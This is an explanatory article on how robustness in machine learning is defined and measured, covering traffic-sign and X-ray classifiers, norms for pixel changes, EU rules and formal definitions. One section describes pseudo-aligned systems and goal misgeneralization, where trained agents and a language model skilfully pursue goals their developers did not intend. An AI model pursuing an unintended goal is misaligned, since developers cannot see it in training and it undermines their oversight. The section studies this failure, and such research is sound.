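# Robustness in machine learning: how it is defined and measured, and whether retraining on generated tests improves it

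## Models, test inputs and the question of robustness

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps working as intended when its circumstances change, such as when there is fog in front of a camera, X-rays come from a different hospital, or a question is reworded. Researchers have studied robustness most closely in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and later in language models, which take in and produce text. Robustness matters in practice because a model can score very well in the laboratory and then fail on inputs that a person would find easy.

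Robustness has no settled definition. Papers mostly agree that it means one thing stays stable while another changes, but they differ on what stays stable, what changes, and by how much.

### How an image classifier is trained and tested

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. The classifiers in Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), *Robustness testing of AI systems*, are neural networks that sort small photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. A network receives each photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is 3,072 numbers. It uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to calculate a probability for every class from these numbers, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

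Developers set the rules of that arithmetic by training the network instead of writing them by hand. They collect training data, which are examples labeled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until most of its answers are right. A network can have millions of parameters.

To do this, the algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given example, called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Unlike a count of mistakes, the loss changes a little whenever the network gets slightly better or worse, so the algorithm can work out which way to adjust the network.

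The training algorithm uses the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each number in the calculation increases. In training, those numbers are the parameters, and the algorithm adjusts them in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss. The gradient can also be calculated for the pixels of an input image while the parameters stay fixed. It then shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss and make the model do worse. Robustness research relies heavily on this second use.

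Developers often fine-tune a network, which means taking one already trained on a large general collection of photographs and continuing the training on their own, smaller collection. Berghoff and colleagues fine-tuned one network for traffic signs and trained a second, smaller one from scratch.

Before training, developers set aside some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, which the training algorithm never sees. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right. Developers test on held-out examples because a network with millions of parameters can do well on its training examples partly by memorising them. The German sign collection has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. On the test images, the fine-tuned network reached 99.0% accuracy, or roughly 126 mistakes, and the smaller one reached 97.4%. Accuracy on unaltered test images like these is called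 clean accuracy.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, for example the same cameras, country and years. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model will do well on new inputs from that source, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on inputs from elsewhere. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Machine Learning Testing* that test data usually do not fully represent future data.

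Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and an Indiana hospital network. They measured the probability that a neural network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A neural network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

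Part of the explanation is that the network could score well without using the appearance of the lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the NIH, so an image's source strongly predicted its label. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ranked X-rays purely by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test set. The hospital was also easy to identify from the image. A separate network trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that shows up in the corner of the X-ray. It could have identified the hospital without the token, since most regions of a typical NIH image were enough.

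They then tested the explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Someone choosing between the two networks by held-out score would therefore have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

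The Indiana scores are imprecise because the set contained only 39 images with pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). Performance also does not always drop at a new hospital. It was clearly worse in three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made, and networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as on their own held-out images. A developer cannot tell from a held-out score whether performance will drop at a new hospital.

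According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, however, image classifiers largely keep their ranking from one dataset to another, although their accuracy figures change even between similar datasets. So a test set can be a fair guide to which of two models is better even if it poorly predicts their accuracy on a new dataset. Rankings are less stable for language models, which are tested on many tasks at once.

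### One road sign, three kinds of change

A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a German sign that warns of children, a white triangle with a red border and small dark figures inside. The next picture of such a sign might differ from this one in at least three distinct ways.

An attacker may alter the pixels on purpose, using the gradient or just trying many possibilities to find a change too slight for a person to care about that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US standards institute NIST, lists among the well-known cases a vision system that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs. The German sign classifiers were very vulnerable to small pixel changes. When Berghoff and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by less than a set amount, about half the images withstood every change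 tried on the smaller network, and virtually none did on the fine-tuned one, which had the higher clean accuracy. This shows that a network with 99.0% clean accuracy can have almost no robustness to such changes. It does not show that higher accuracy reduces robustness, because Berghoff and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the design of the networks and the resolution of their inputs.

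Fog changes nearly every pixel of an image by a large amount, but it does not target the classifier's weaknesses. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) lists bad weather among the conditions in which cameras degrade severely, and its system adds laser ranging to the camera partly for that reason. Since waiting for bad weather is slow, researchers often use images whose difficulty they can set. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) uses a traffic-sign collection with 12 kinds of difficult condition, including weather, each at five levels of severity. The networks were trained using 19,610 images free of such conditions, then tested on snow and rain at every level.

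The last possibility is that the photograph comes from another country. The Austrian sign for the same hazard has the same triangle with a slightly different drawing in it. To isolate the effect of the drawing, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, took photographs of signs on Austrian highways, replaced only the pictogram, and applied identical blur, noise and rain to each national version. Networks trained on the German drawings scored 98.85% on German test images and 82.03% on Austrian ones. Networks trained on the Austrian drawings showed a similar drop, from 98.89% on Austrian images to 83.94% on German ones. A few signs caused most of the drop. For example, the German-trained networks recognised the Austrian sign for trucks with trailers 1.13% of the time, often mistaking it for the plain truck sign.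 These composite images had the same backgrounds and lighting in both versions, whereas a real photograph from abroad would usually also show a different road and come from a different camera.

The deliberate pixel change and the simulated fog are both perturbations, changes that someone makes to an existing input, believing that the correct answer stays the same. The foreign photograph is a new picture, not an altered one. It is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Real fog is also distribution shift if all the training images were taken in clear weather.

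### How large is a pixel change?

To say that a classifier withstands "small" changes, we need a way to measure their size. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If these become 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the differences are +0.03, −0.04 and 0.

The maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest of these differences, ignoring sign, which here is 0.04. The Euclidean norm, written L2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm, as the second and third rows below show.

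| Change to the three pixels | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| +0.04, −0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0, 0, +0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| +0.15, +0.30, 0 (fog) | 0.30 | 0.34 |

A limit on the maximum norm restricts how far each pixel value can change, but allows all of them to change by that amount. A limit on the Euclidean norm restricts the combined change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A Euclidean limit means little without the image size, because the same change to every pixel value gives a larger norm in a larger image. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 at any resolution, but a Euclidean norm of about 0.55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 5.2 for a 299-by-299 one, the two input sizes that Berghoff and colleagues used.

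The gradient can be used to estimate how much a change of a given size can affect the loss. Suppose that for the three-pixel image it is 2, −3 and 0. Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, brightening the second lowers it, and brightening the third has no effect. The change in the first row of the table then raises the loss by about 2 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.18. This is approximate because the gradient itself changes as the image does. If the classifier has two classes and gave the right one a probability of 0.52, that probability drops to roughly 0.43 and the classifier picks the wrong class.

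Real images have thousands of numbers, and the effects of small changes to them add up. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 numbers changes by 0.01, too little to see, in the direction that increases the loss. If each change adds 0.001 to the loss, the total rise is about 3, enough to lower a classifier's confidence in the right class from 99% to about 5%.

The fog in the last row mixes each pixel equally with a light grey of 0.80. By either norm, this change is several times larger than the one that flipped the answer, though a driver might still read the sign easily. A norm measures how far the pixels have moved, which is a poor measure of how much harder the picture has become to read. The norm can't be used for the Austrian photograph because there is no original to subtract from it. The same is more or less true of a reworded question to a language model.

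### Two questions

What a paper means by "90% robust" depends on which changes it tested and which images it counted. Berghoff and colleagues' two networks both scored at least 93.9% against random noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness, but one of them scored close to zero against small independent pixel changes. A single robustness figure would have hidden that weakness. Scores can also fall when changes are combined. In one test, 94.7% of images withstood shifting and 93.0% withstood rescaling, but only 85.5% withstood the two together. The denominator can vary too. Berghoff and colleagues counted only images that the network had classified correctly before any change. Under that rule, a model with 80% clean accuracy and a robustness score of 90% gets 72% of all test images right under the changes tried. A paper that divides by all the images would report the 72%.

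The other question is whether a poor score can be improved. Berghoff and colleagues thought it promising to use such tests to improve the training data, for instance with altered or synthetic images. Many papers have since made the stronger claim that a model becomes more robust when developers generate test inputs automatically, usually by altering existing ones, and train it further with those inputs added to its data. Scores often do rise afterwards, but the model has also had more training, and the new score may come from tests much like the ones it has just trained on.

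## What a robustness claim must specify, and how papers differ

To check a claim that a model is robust, a reader must know what has to stay the same and what may change. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) reviewed 380 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined".

### The four parts of a claim

In 2023 Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a definition of robustness meant to cover the word's various uses in machine learning. In their view, a system is robust only in some respect and against something. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues agree in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European robustness standards.

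The definition has four parts. The robustness target is whatever has to stay stable, such as a model's accuracy or the label it predicts. The robustness modifier is whatever changes, such as the input image, the hospital that supplies the X-rays, or the model itself. The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. The tolerance is how much the target may change before the model no longer counts as robust.

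In symbols, let T be the target under the original conditions and T_m the target after the modifier changes to m. Let d measure the difference between the two. For a domain D and a tolerance α, the target is robust if

d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Whether the road-sign networks from the last section count as robust depends on the tolerance. The target is accuracy, the modifier is which country's drawing is on the sign, and the domain contains the German and Austrian drawings. Networks trained on German drawings lost 16.8 percentage points of accuracy on Austrian ones, so they are robust if the tolerance is 20 points but not if it is 5.

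The words "for every m" make this a worst-case definition, so one failure anywhere in the domain makes the claim false, however rare it is. Many published scores are averages instead. Suppose a network loses 1 point of accuracy in each of nine kinds of weather and 41 points in a tenth kind. Its average loss of 5 points meets a 5-point tolerance, but its worst loss of 41 points does not. A paper that reports a robustness score must therefore also say how it combined the results.

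Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as causal. A robustness claim is about what would happen to the target if a person or a natural cause, such as the weather, changed the modifier, even if no such change ever occurs. The modifier must therefore come before the target in the chain from collecting data to using the model. A target that does not depend on the modifier at all is trivially robust.

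They also distinguish testing robustness, which means varying the conditions while keeping the model fixed, from improving it, which means comparing one way of building the model with the default way under fixed conditions. Retraining on generated tests is a way of trying to improve robustness, so any claim that it works depends on which default the developer compared it with.

### Is robustness a concept of its own?

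Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from generalization, in reply to the view that the two are the same. Generalization in its narrow sense means doing well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They argue that it concerns a fixed environment, while robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes. They consider generalization necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The pneumonia networks support the claim that it is not sufficient, since the one with the better held-out score did worse in Indiana.

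The "necessary" part is less secure. A classifier that labels every photograph as a stop sign never changes its answer, so its predictions satisfy the formula for any change of input and any tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote say that analysing a model's robustness makes sense only once the model generalizes well enough, but the formula does not include that condition. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the model's clean accuracy.

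"Generalization" can also mean doing well on data from a different source, which is closer to what many people mean by robustness. Freiesleben and Grote still prefer their own term. They object that this wider sense of generalization doesn't specify which new source the model must handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and that it applies only to performance, not to predictions or explanations. The first objection is weak, because most uses of the word "robust" don't specify these things either. The second is stronger, because researchers also ask whether an explanation stays the same when the model changes, and they can't find that out by measuring accuracy on new data.

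They also reject extrapolation and uncertainty estimates as substitutes for robustness. Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data while the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed, but robustness also covers cases where that relation changes. For example, loss of smell was a clearer sign of COVID-19 in 2020 than it was with the variants of late 2022. Uncertainty estimates weight each scenario by its likelihood, so a disastrous but improbable one may hardly affect them, whereas a robustness claim fails if any scenario in its domain breaks the tolerance.

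Freiesleben and Grote fit many kinds of robustness into the same four parts, which counters the view that robustness is a loose umbrella term for things with no common structure. But this common form is very general, and almost any statement that one thing depends little on another would fit it. The kinds may still have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The German sign classifier, which withstood random noise and rotation but almost no small pixel attacks, suggests that this is often the case. People who hold the umbrella view are therefore wrong about the definition, but they would be right in practice to assume nothing about one kind of robustness from evidence about another.

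### Definitions in use

The definitions in the table below come from software engineering, international standards and machine learning. The oldest tradition is that of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Zhang and colleagues quote its glossary in their survey of machine learning testing. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a report on neural networks by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances".

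In the last row, the model itself changes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that its model would have approved the loan if their debts had been lower. If the bank retrains the model while the applicant is paying off the debts, lowering them may no longer be enough for approval.

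| Definition | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE software glossary | Correct functioning | Inputs and environment | "Invalid" inputs and "stressful" conditions, without limits | Blank |
| ISO/IEC report on neural networks | Level of performance, by any of several measures | Circumstances | Everything | Blank |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probability of a correct answer | Data, training program or software framework | Blank | Blank |
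| Adversarial robustness, in its usual form | Predicted label | Input | Every change up to a stated size | Zero: the label must not change |
| Robustness to natural changes, as in Tocchetti and colleagues | Performance | Images the model receives | Naturally occurring alterations, not listed | Blank |
| Robustness of advice, as in Kostrzewa and Zięba | Whether the advice still works | The model | Eight kinds of model change | Zero for each changed model |

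Most of the blanks are in the last two columns. Authors usually say what should stay stable and roughly what may change, but not how stable or by how much. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the model's correctness before a perturbation minus its correctness after it. This definition sets no pass mark, and two testers who choose different perturbations will get different numbers for the same model.

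A claim of adversarial robustness fills all four columns once the paper states the size limit and the norm, and the exact formulas differ in important ways. The domain is easy to specify because it includes only small changes to pixel values, but these are a small part of what can go wrong on a road.

The ISO/IEC definition, by contrast, is too broad because it covers any circumstances. Freiesleben and Grote point to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every model does badly on some kind of data. No model could therefore meet the definition as written, and a tester has to narrow it before applying it. Tamponi and colleagues also note that the ISO/IEC report is under copyright and not freely available, so researchers often rely on other definitions.

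Some definitions of robustness cover changes that nobody could list in advance. Tamponi and colleagues cite one such definition, the ability to handle unforeseen changes in real-world data. This is arguably what users want most, but a test can only include changes that the tester has thought of or happened to collect.

### Keeping a skill and keeping a goal

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, distinguishes two ways a system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It can lose its skill, or it can keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal.

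In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered trained systems that have their own objectives. They called such a system robustly aligned if its objective matches the training objective across different conditions, and pseudo-aligned if the two match only on the training data. Developers cannot tell these apart by training performance, because both kinds of system do well in training.

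In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by trial and error on a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to get to the end.

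In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a language model. They gave the model worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown quantities, where the right first step was to ask the user for their values. When a problem had no unknowns, the model still asked needless questions, such as what 6 was.

An ordinary robustness score would not distinguish an agent that falls into a pit from one that runs skilfully past the coin, because both fail to collect it and lose the same reward. To tell them apart, a tester needs to measure both how competent the agent is and what goal it is pursuing. The second measure is harder to define, because nobody observes a goal directly and several goals may fit the same behaviour. The distinction matters most for capable systems, since one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that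 stops working.

### What inconsistent definitions cost

If researchers measure robustness in different ways, their results may not support any overall conclusion. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of models that monitor the condition of machines and parts such as batteries and bearings. These models have some physical knowledge built in, such as an equation for how a crack grows. A common argument for this approach is that it makes models more robust.

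The studies reviewed by Braun and colleagues defined and tested robustness in different ways. Some tested how noisy sensor data affected models, and another tested a change in the data's source. One defined robustness as prediction errors that varied little between battery types and operating conditions. Another defined it as an absence of false alarms, and tested this on a single turbine with one documented fault. Braun and colleagues judged the results promising but too inconsistent to combine, and called the overall evidence inconclusive.

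Even a shared definition would not have settled the matter, because many of the studies did not compare their model with the same model without the physics. A better score might therefore have come from a larger network or more careful tuning. Studies with that comparison would still have been hard to combine because they measured different things.

Kostrzewa and Zięba were able to measure how much the choice of definition matters. The methods they examined for producing robust advice had each come with a published score, but their inventors had tested them against different changes to the model. Kostrzewa and Zięba put six such methods and two ordinary ones through the same tests. They changed each model in eight ways:

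- retraining from new random starting values
- resampling the training data
- deleting some of the data
- adding new data
- flipping some of the labels
- changing the training settings
- changing the network's design
- making small random changes to its parameters

They worked with four datasets, trained five original networks on each, and made 25 changed versions of every network for each kind of change.

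The results depended heavily on the kind of change. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of the advice from a method called APΔS still worked after small changes to the parameters, but only 11% still worked after retraining from new starting values. These results do not contradict APΔS's statistical guarantee, which covers only small parameter changes. Small parameter changes were the mildest of the eight kinds, altering 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for resampled training data.

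The choice of denominator mattered too. On a wine-quality dataset, 72.8% of the advice from a method called ROAR-LIME worked on the original model, and 93.1% of that working advice still worked after the model was changed. Of all requests for advice, 67.8% led to advice that worked both before and after.

The definition mattered more for some methods than for others. At least 99.4% of the advice from the RobX method remained valid in every combination of dataset and change. The tradeoff was that its advice required people to make larger changes to their circumstances, which a robustness score alone does not measure.

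### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, robustness is about to become a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, in its April 2026 wording, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Systems that continue to learn after release must limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort what they learn next.

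The Act covers attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, which lists both inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with its training data. Adversarial robustness, as researchers call it, therefore falls largely under cybersecurity in the Act, and a company's robustness team might not be responsible for it.

Article 15 specifies several modifiers but no domain, and no tolerance beyond "appropriate" and "possible". Tamponi and colleagues criticise it for setting general aims without measures or thresholds. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in it and in the related provisions for general-purpose models. The vagueness is partly deliberate, since one law has to cover everything from exam grading to medical scanners. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development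 of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the law. Tamponi and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline. The only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted by then was the ISO/IEC report, which gives an overview of methods and covers only neural networks.

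This delay helped to change the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. It postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

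### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports a company's claim, so the claim must be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements for such audits from them. They then asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each requirement.

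In their account, a testable claim specifies the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. For example, a claim could be that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated strength. The claim should also define where the system ends, since a failure may come from a data feed or another company's software rather than the model, and list what the audit leaves out and why.

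This is close to the four-part definition, but the pass mark is different. Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance limits how far the target may move, whereas the example from Owotogbe and colleagues sets a floor. Suppose fog lowers one classifier's accuracy from 99% to 88% and another's from 86% to 84%. Only the second is robust with a tolerance of 5 points, and only the first with a floor of 85%. A driver would prefer the first classifier, so a floor is often more useful for safety. A tolerance is better for finding out how sensitive a model is to fog.

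Respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the listed requirements in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's threshold for strong support. Two comments led to a 44th requirement, on parts from outside suppliers. This is modest evidence, because only 143 of the 1,720 people invited had replied and requirements such as defining an audit's scope are easy to agree with. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether audits that follow the list reach better conclusions.

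### One general standard or standards by field

The main argument for a general standard is that it makes products comparable. If every company chooses its own measure, a regulator cannot tell which product is more robust, and a company can choose a measure that makes its product look good. A few general standards are also easier to write and keep up to date than dozens of specialised ones. Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's research centre favours a small number of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

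The case for separate standards is that the relevant changes differ even between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network detected kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The second detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, and its developers tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured the same target, the ability to rank diseased cases above healthy ones, but the modifiers and domains had nothing in common. A general standard would have to either require both sets of tests for every product or leave the choice of tests open.

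Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose three layers. A general standard would set the vocabulary and principles, standards for each field would list the changes that matter there, and a public collection of recommended methods would be updated between revisions. The Commission's formal request for standards allows for this, since the Commission asked for specifications by use where relevant. However, the plan gives the standards bodies many more documents to write when they were already late with the general ones. Letting companies propose methods for the collection is also risky, because they have a reason to propose tests that their products pass.

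Respondents in the audit study could support both shared measures and tests adapted to the field, and every item on the list they rated received at least moderate support. The two approaches are compatible if they cover different parts of a claim. A general standard could require every company to state the target, modifier, domain and tolerance, and to report the worst result as well as the average. Specialists in road vehicles could then decide how thick the fog in their tests should be, and radiologists could decide which scanners to include.

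## Exact definitions for small input changes

Even with the same norm and size limit, a model can be robust under one definition and not under another, because the definitions compare its answer on the altered input with different things. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three such comparisons in the literature. Another common definition limits how far the model's scores may move, and another allows a small probability of failure.

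Suppose someone changes an input x into x′ by at most ε (epsilon), measured by a chosen norm. The model's answers are f(x) and f(x′), and the correct answers are c(x) and c(x′). The model gives every class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class, and s(x) is the list of scores for x. The tester sets the limits L and δ (delta) in advance.

| Requirement at input x | Formula | Scope |
|---|---|---|
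| Constant prediction | f(x′) = f(x) | Every x′ within ε |
| Original label | f(x′) = c(x) | Every x′ within ε |
| True label | f(x′) = c(x′) | Every x′ within ε |
| Lipschitz | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ | Every x′ within ε |
| Probabilistic | f(x′) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ | A random x′ within ε |

Each row concerns a single input, so these are definitions of local robustness. Global robustness concerns all inputs at once.

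A model meets the original-label requirement exactly when its prediction is correct on the original input and stays the same under every permitted change. If no permitted change alters the correct answer, then c(x′) = c(x), so the original-label and true-label requirements are the same. The top three rows of the table are therefore equivalent when the model is correct on the original input and no permitted change alters the correct answer.

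Most papers use the original-label version, largely because test sets already include c(x), whereas someone has to look at the altered image to determine c(x′). Testing whether the prediction stays constant requires no labels.

### Two models on 100 images

Suppose three models classify the same 100 images of digits, and no permitted change alters which digit an image shows. Model A gets 90 right. Under the worst permitted change, 60 of those answers stay right, and 6 of its 10 errors keep the same wrong label. Model B gets 70 right, of which 58 stay right, and 20 of its 30 errors keep the same wrong label. Model C answers "7" for every image, so it is right only on the 10 images that are sevens.

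| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Robust accuracy (original label) | 60% | 58% | 10% |
| Stability (constant prediction) | 66% | 78% | 100% |
| Share of correct answers kept | 67% | 83% | 100% |

A leads B on robust accuracy, and B leads A on stability and on the share of correct answers kept. Stability counts B's 20 unchanged errors as successes, which raises its score. B's share of correct answers kept is high partly because it classified only 70 unaltered images correctly. A is the better choice for most users because it is right far more often on unaltered images and no worse under attack, where its lead of two images in 100 could easily be chance. A paper that reported only stability, or only the share kept, as Berghoff and colleagues did for German signs, would rank B first.

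Model C, like the stop-sign classifier in the last section, is useless but perfectly stable. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, accept this result because they treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties. They connect the two with an inequality for random changes. If a model's clean accuracy is a, its prediction changes with average probability d, and the correct answer changes with average probability e, its accuracy on the altered inputs is at least a − d − e. If a is 95%, d is 3% and e is 1%, the minimum is 91%. For Model C, the minimum is only 10%.

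### When the change alters the right answer

A small change to an input can alter its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The correct label for the new image is 5, but if ε is large enough to permit the change, both the constant-prediction and the original-label requirements still require the model to answer 3, so it can meet them only by making a mistake.

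Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that came with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, it would give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits, then asked people to label them. Their automatic method changed the human label for 37% of the digits, and altering digits by hand changed it for 88%. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones. Those figures are close to the shares of digits whose human label had not changed (63% and 12%), as one would expect if the model kept giving its original answer. The guarantee was valid, but it also covered changes that made the original label wrong.

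A change of 0.01 per pixel is too small to see, so it is safe to assume that the label stays the same. A change of 0.4 is very large. Even at 0.3, the automatic method changed the human label for 21% of digits. With an ε of 0.5, every possible image can be changed into the same uniform mid-grey image. A model that met the original-label requirement on both a 3 and a 5 would have to label the grey image both "3" and "5", so it can meet the requirement for only one digit. The best achievable robust accuracy is therefore about 10%, which Model C already reaches. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, a 2023 thesis, states the general result that when the permitted changes cover the whole input space, a constant model is best by the original-label measure and a perfect model is best by the true-label measure.

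A perfect model can score zero under the original-label requirement. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit changes the correct answer, so a perfect model changes its answer too. If one flip is permitted, the model fails the original-label requirement on every input, although it always meets the true-label requirement.

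A model can also look robust when measured by how many input changes it takes to alter its decision, even though fewer changes are enough to make it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that return yes only if every condition on a list is true. Suppose an application form has many yes-or-no questions, which applicants answer at random. The correct rule is to approve anyone who answers yes to the first two, but the model has learned to require a yes to the first 20. By a formula they proved, an attacker has to change about 10 answers on average to alter the model's decision. The attacker has to change only about one to make the model wrong. The model rejects nearly everyone, so it is almost always wrong when the first two answers are both yes, and on average one of them already is.

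Both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the true-label definition for these reasons. It is the right definition in principle but hard to apply to photographs, because nobody has a formula for c(x′). A better distance measure would not remove the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be enough to classify every image correctly, so anyone who had one would not need the model. In practice, testers can use the original label with a small ε and have people check a sample of the altered images.

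### From one input to all inputs

If global robustness required a constant prediction within ε of every possible input, only a constant classifier would satisfy it. When an image that the model labels 3 is changed into one that it labels 5 in steps smaller than ε, the label must change between two consecutive steps, which violates the requirement. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the same point, noting that any model that gives more than one answer has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between answers.

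Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid this problem. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires robustness only for inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a set level. Leino and colleagues let the model abstain, and require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same answer unless the model abstains on at least one. A model that always abstains also meets this definition. Zhang and colleagues instead call a model globally robust if its numerical output changes by at most a small amount between any two nearby inputs.

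The word "global" has other uses. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses it for the combined effect of several factors, including design choices. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that a precise definition still needs work.

Published robust accuracy is the share of test images at which a local requirement holds, so it is not global in any of these senses. It takes the worst case over changes to each image, then averages over the images.

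### Limits on the scores

The Lipschitz requirement limits how fast a model's scores can change as the input changes. A useful model must predict different classes for different inputs, but it can still meet this requirement everywhere because its scores can shift gradually from favouring one class to favouring another.

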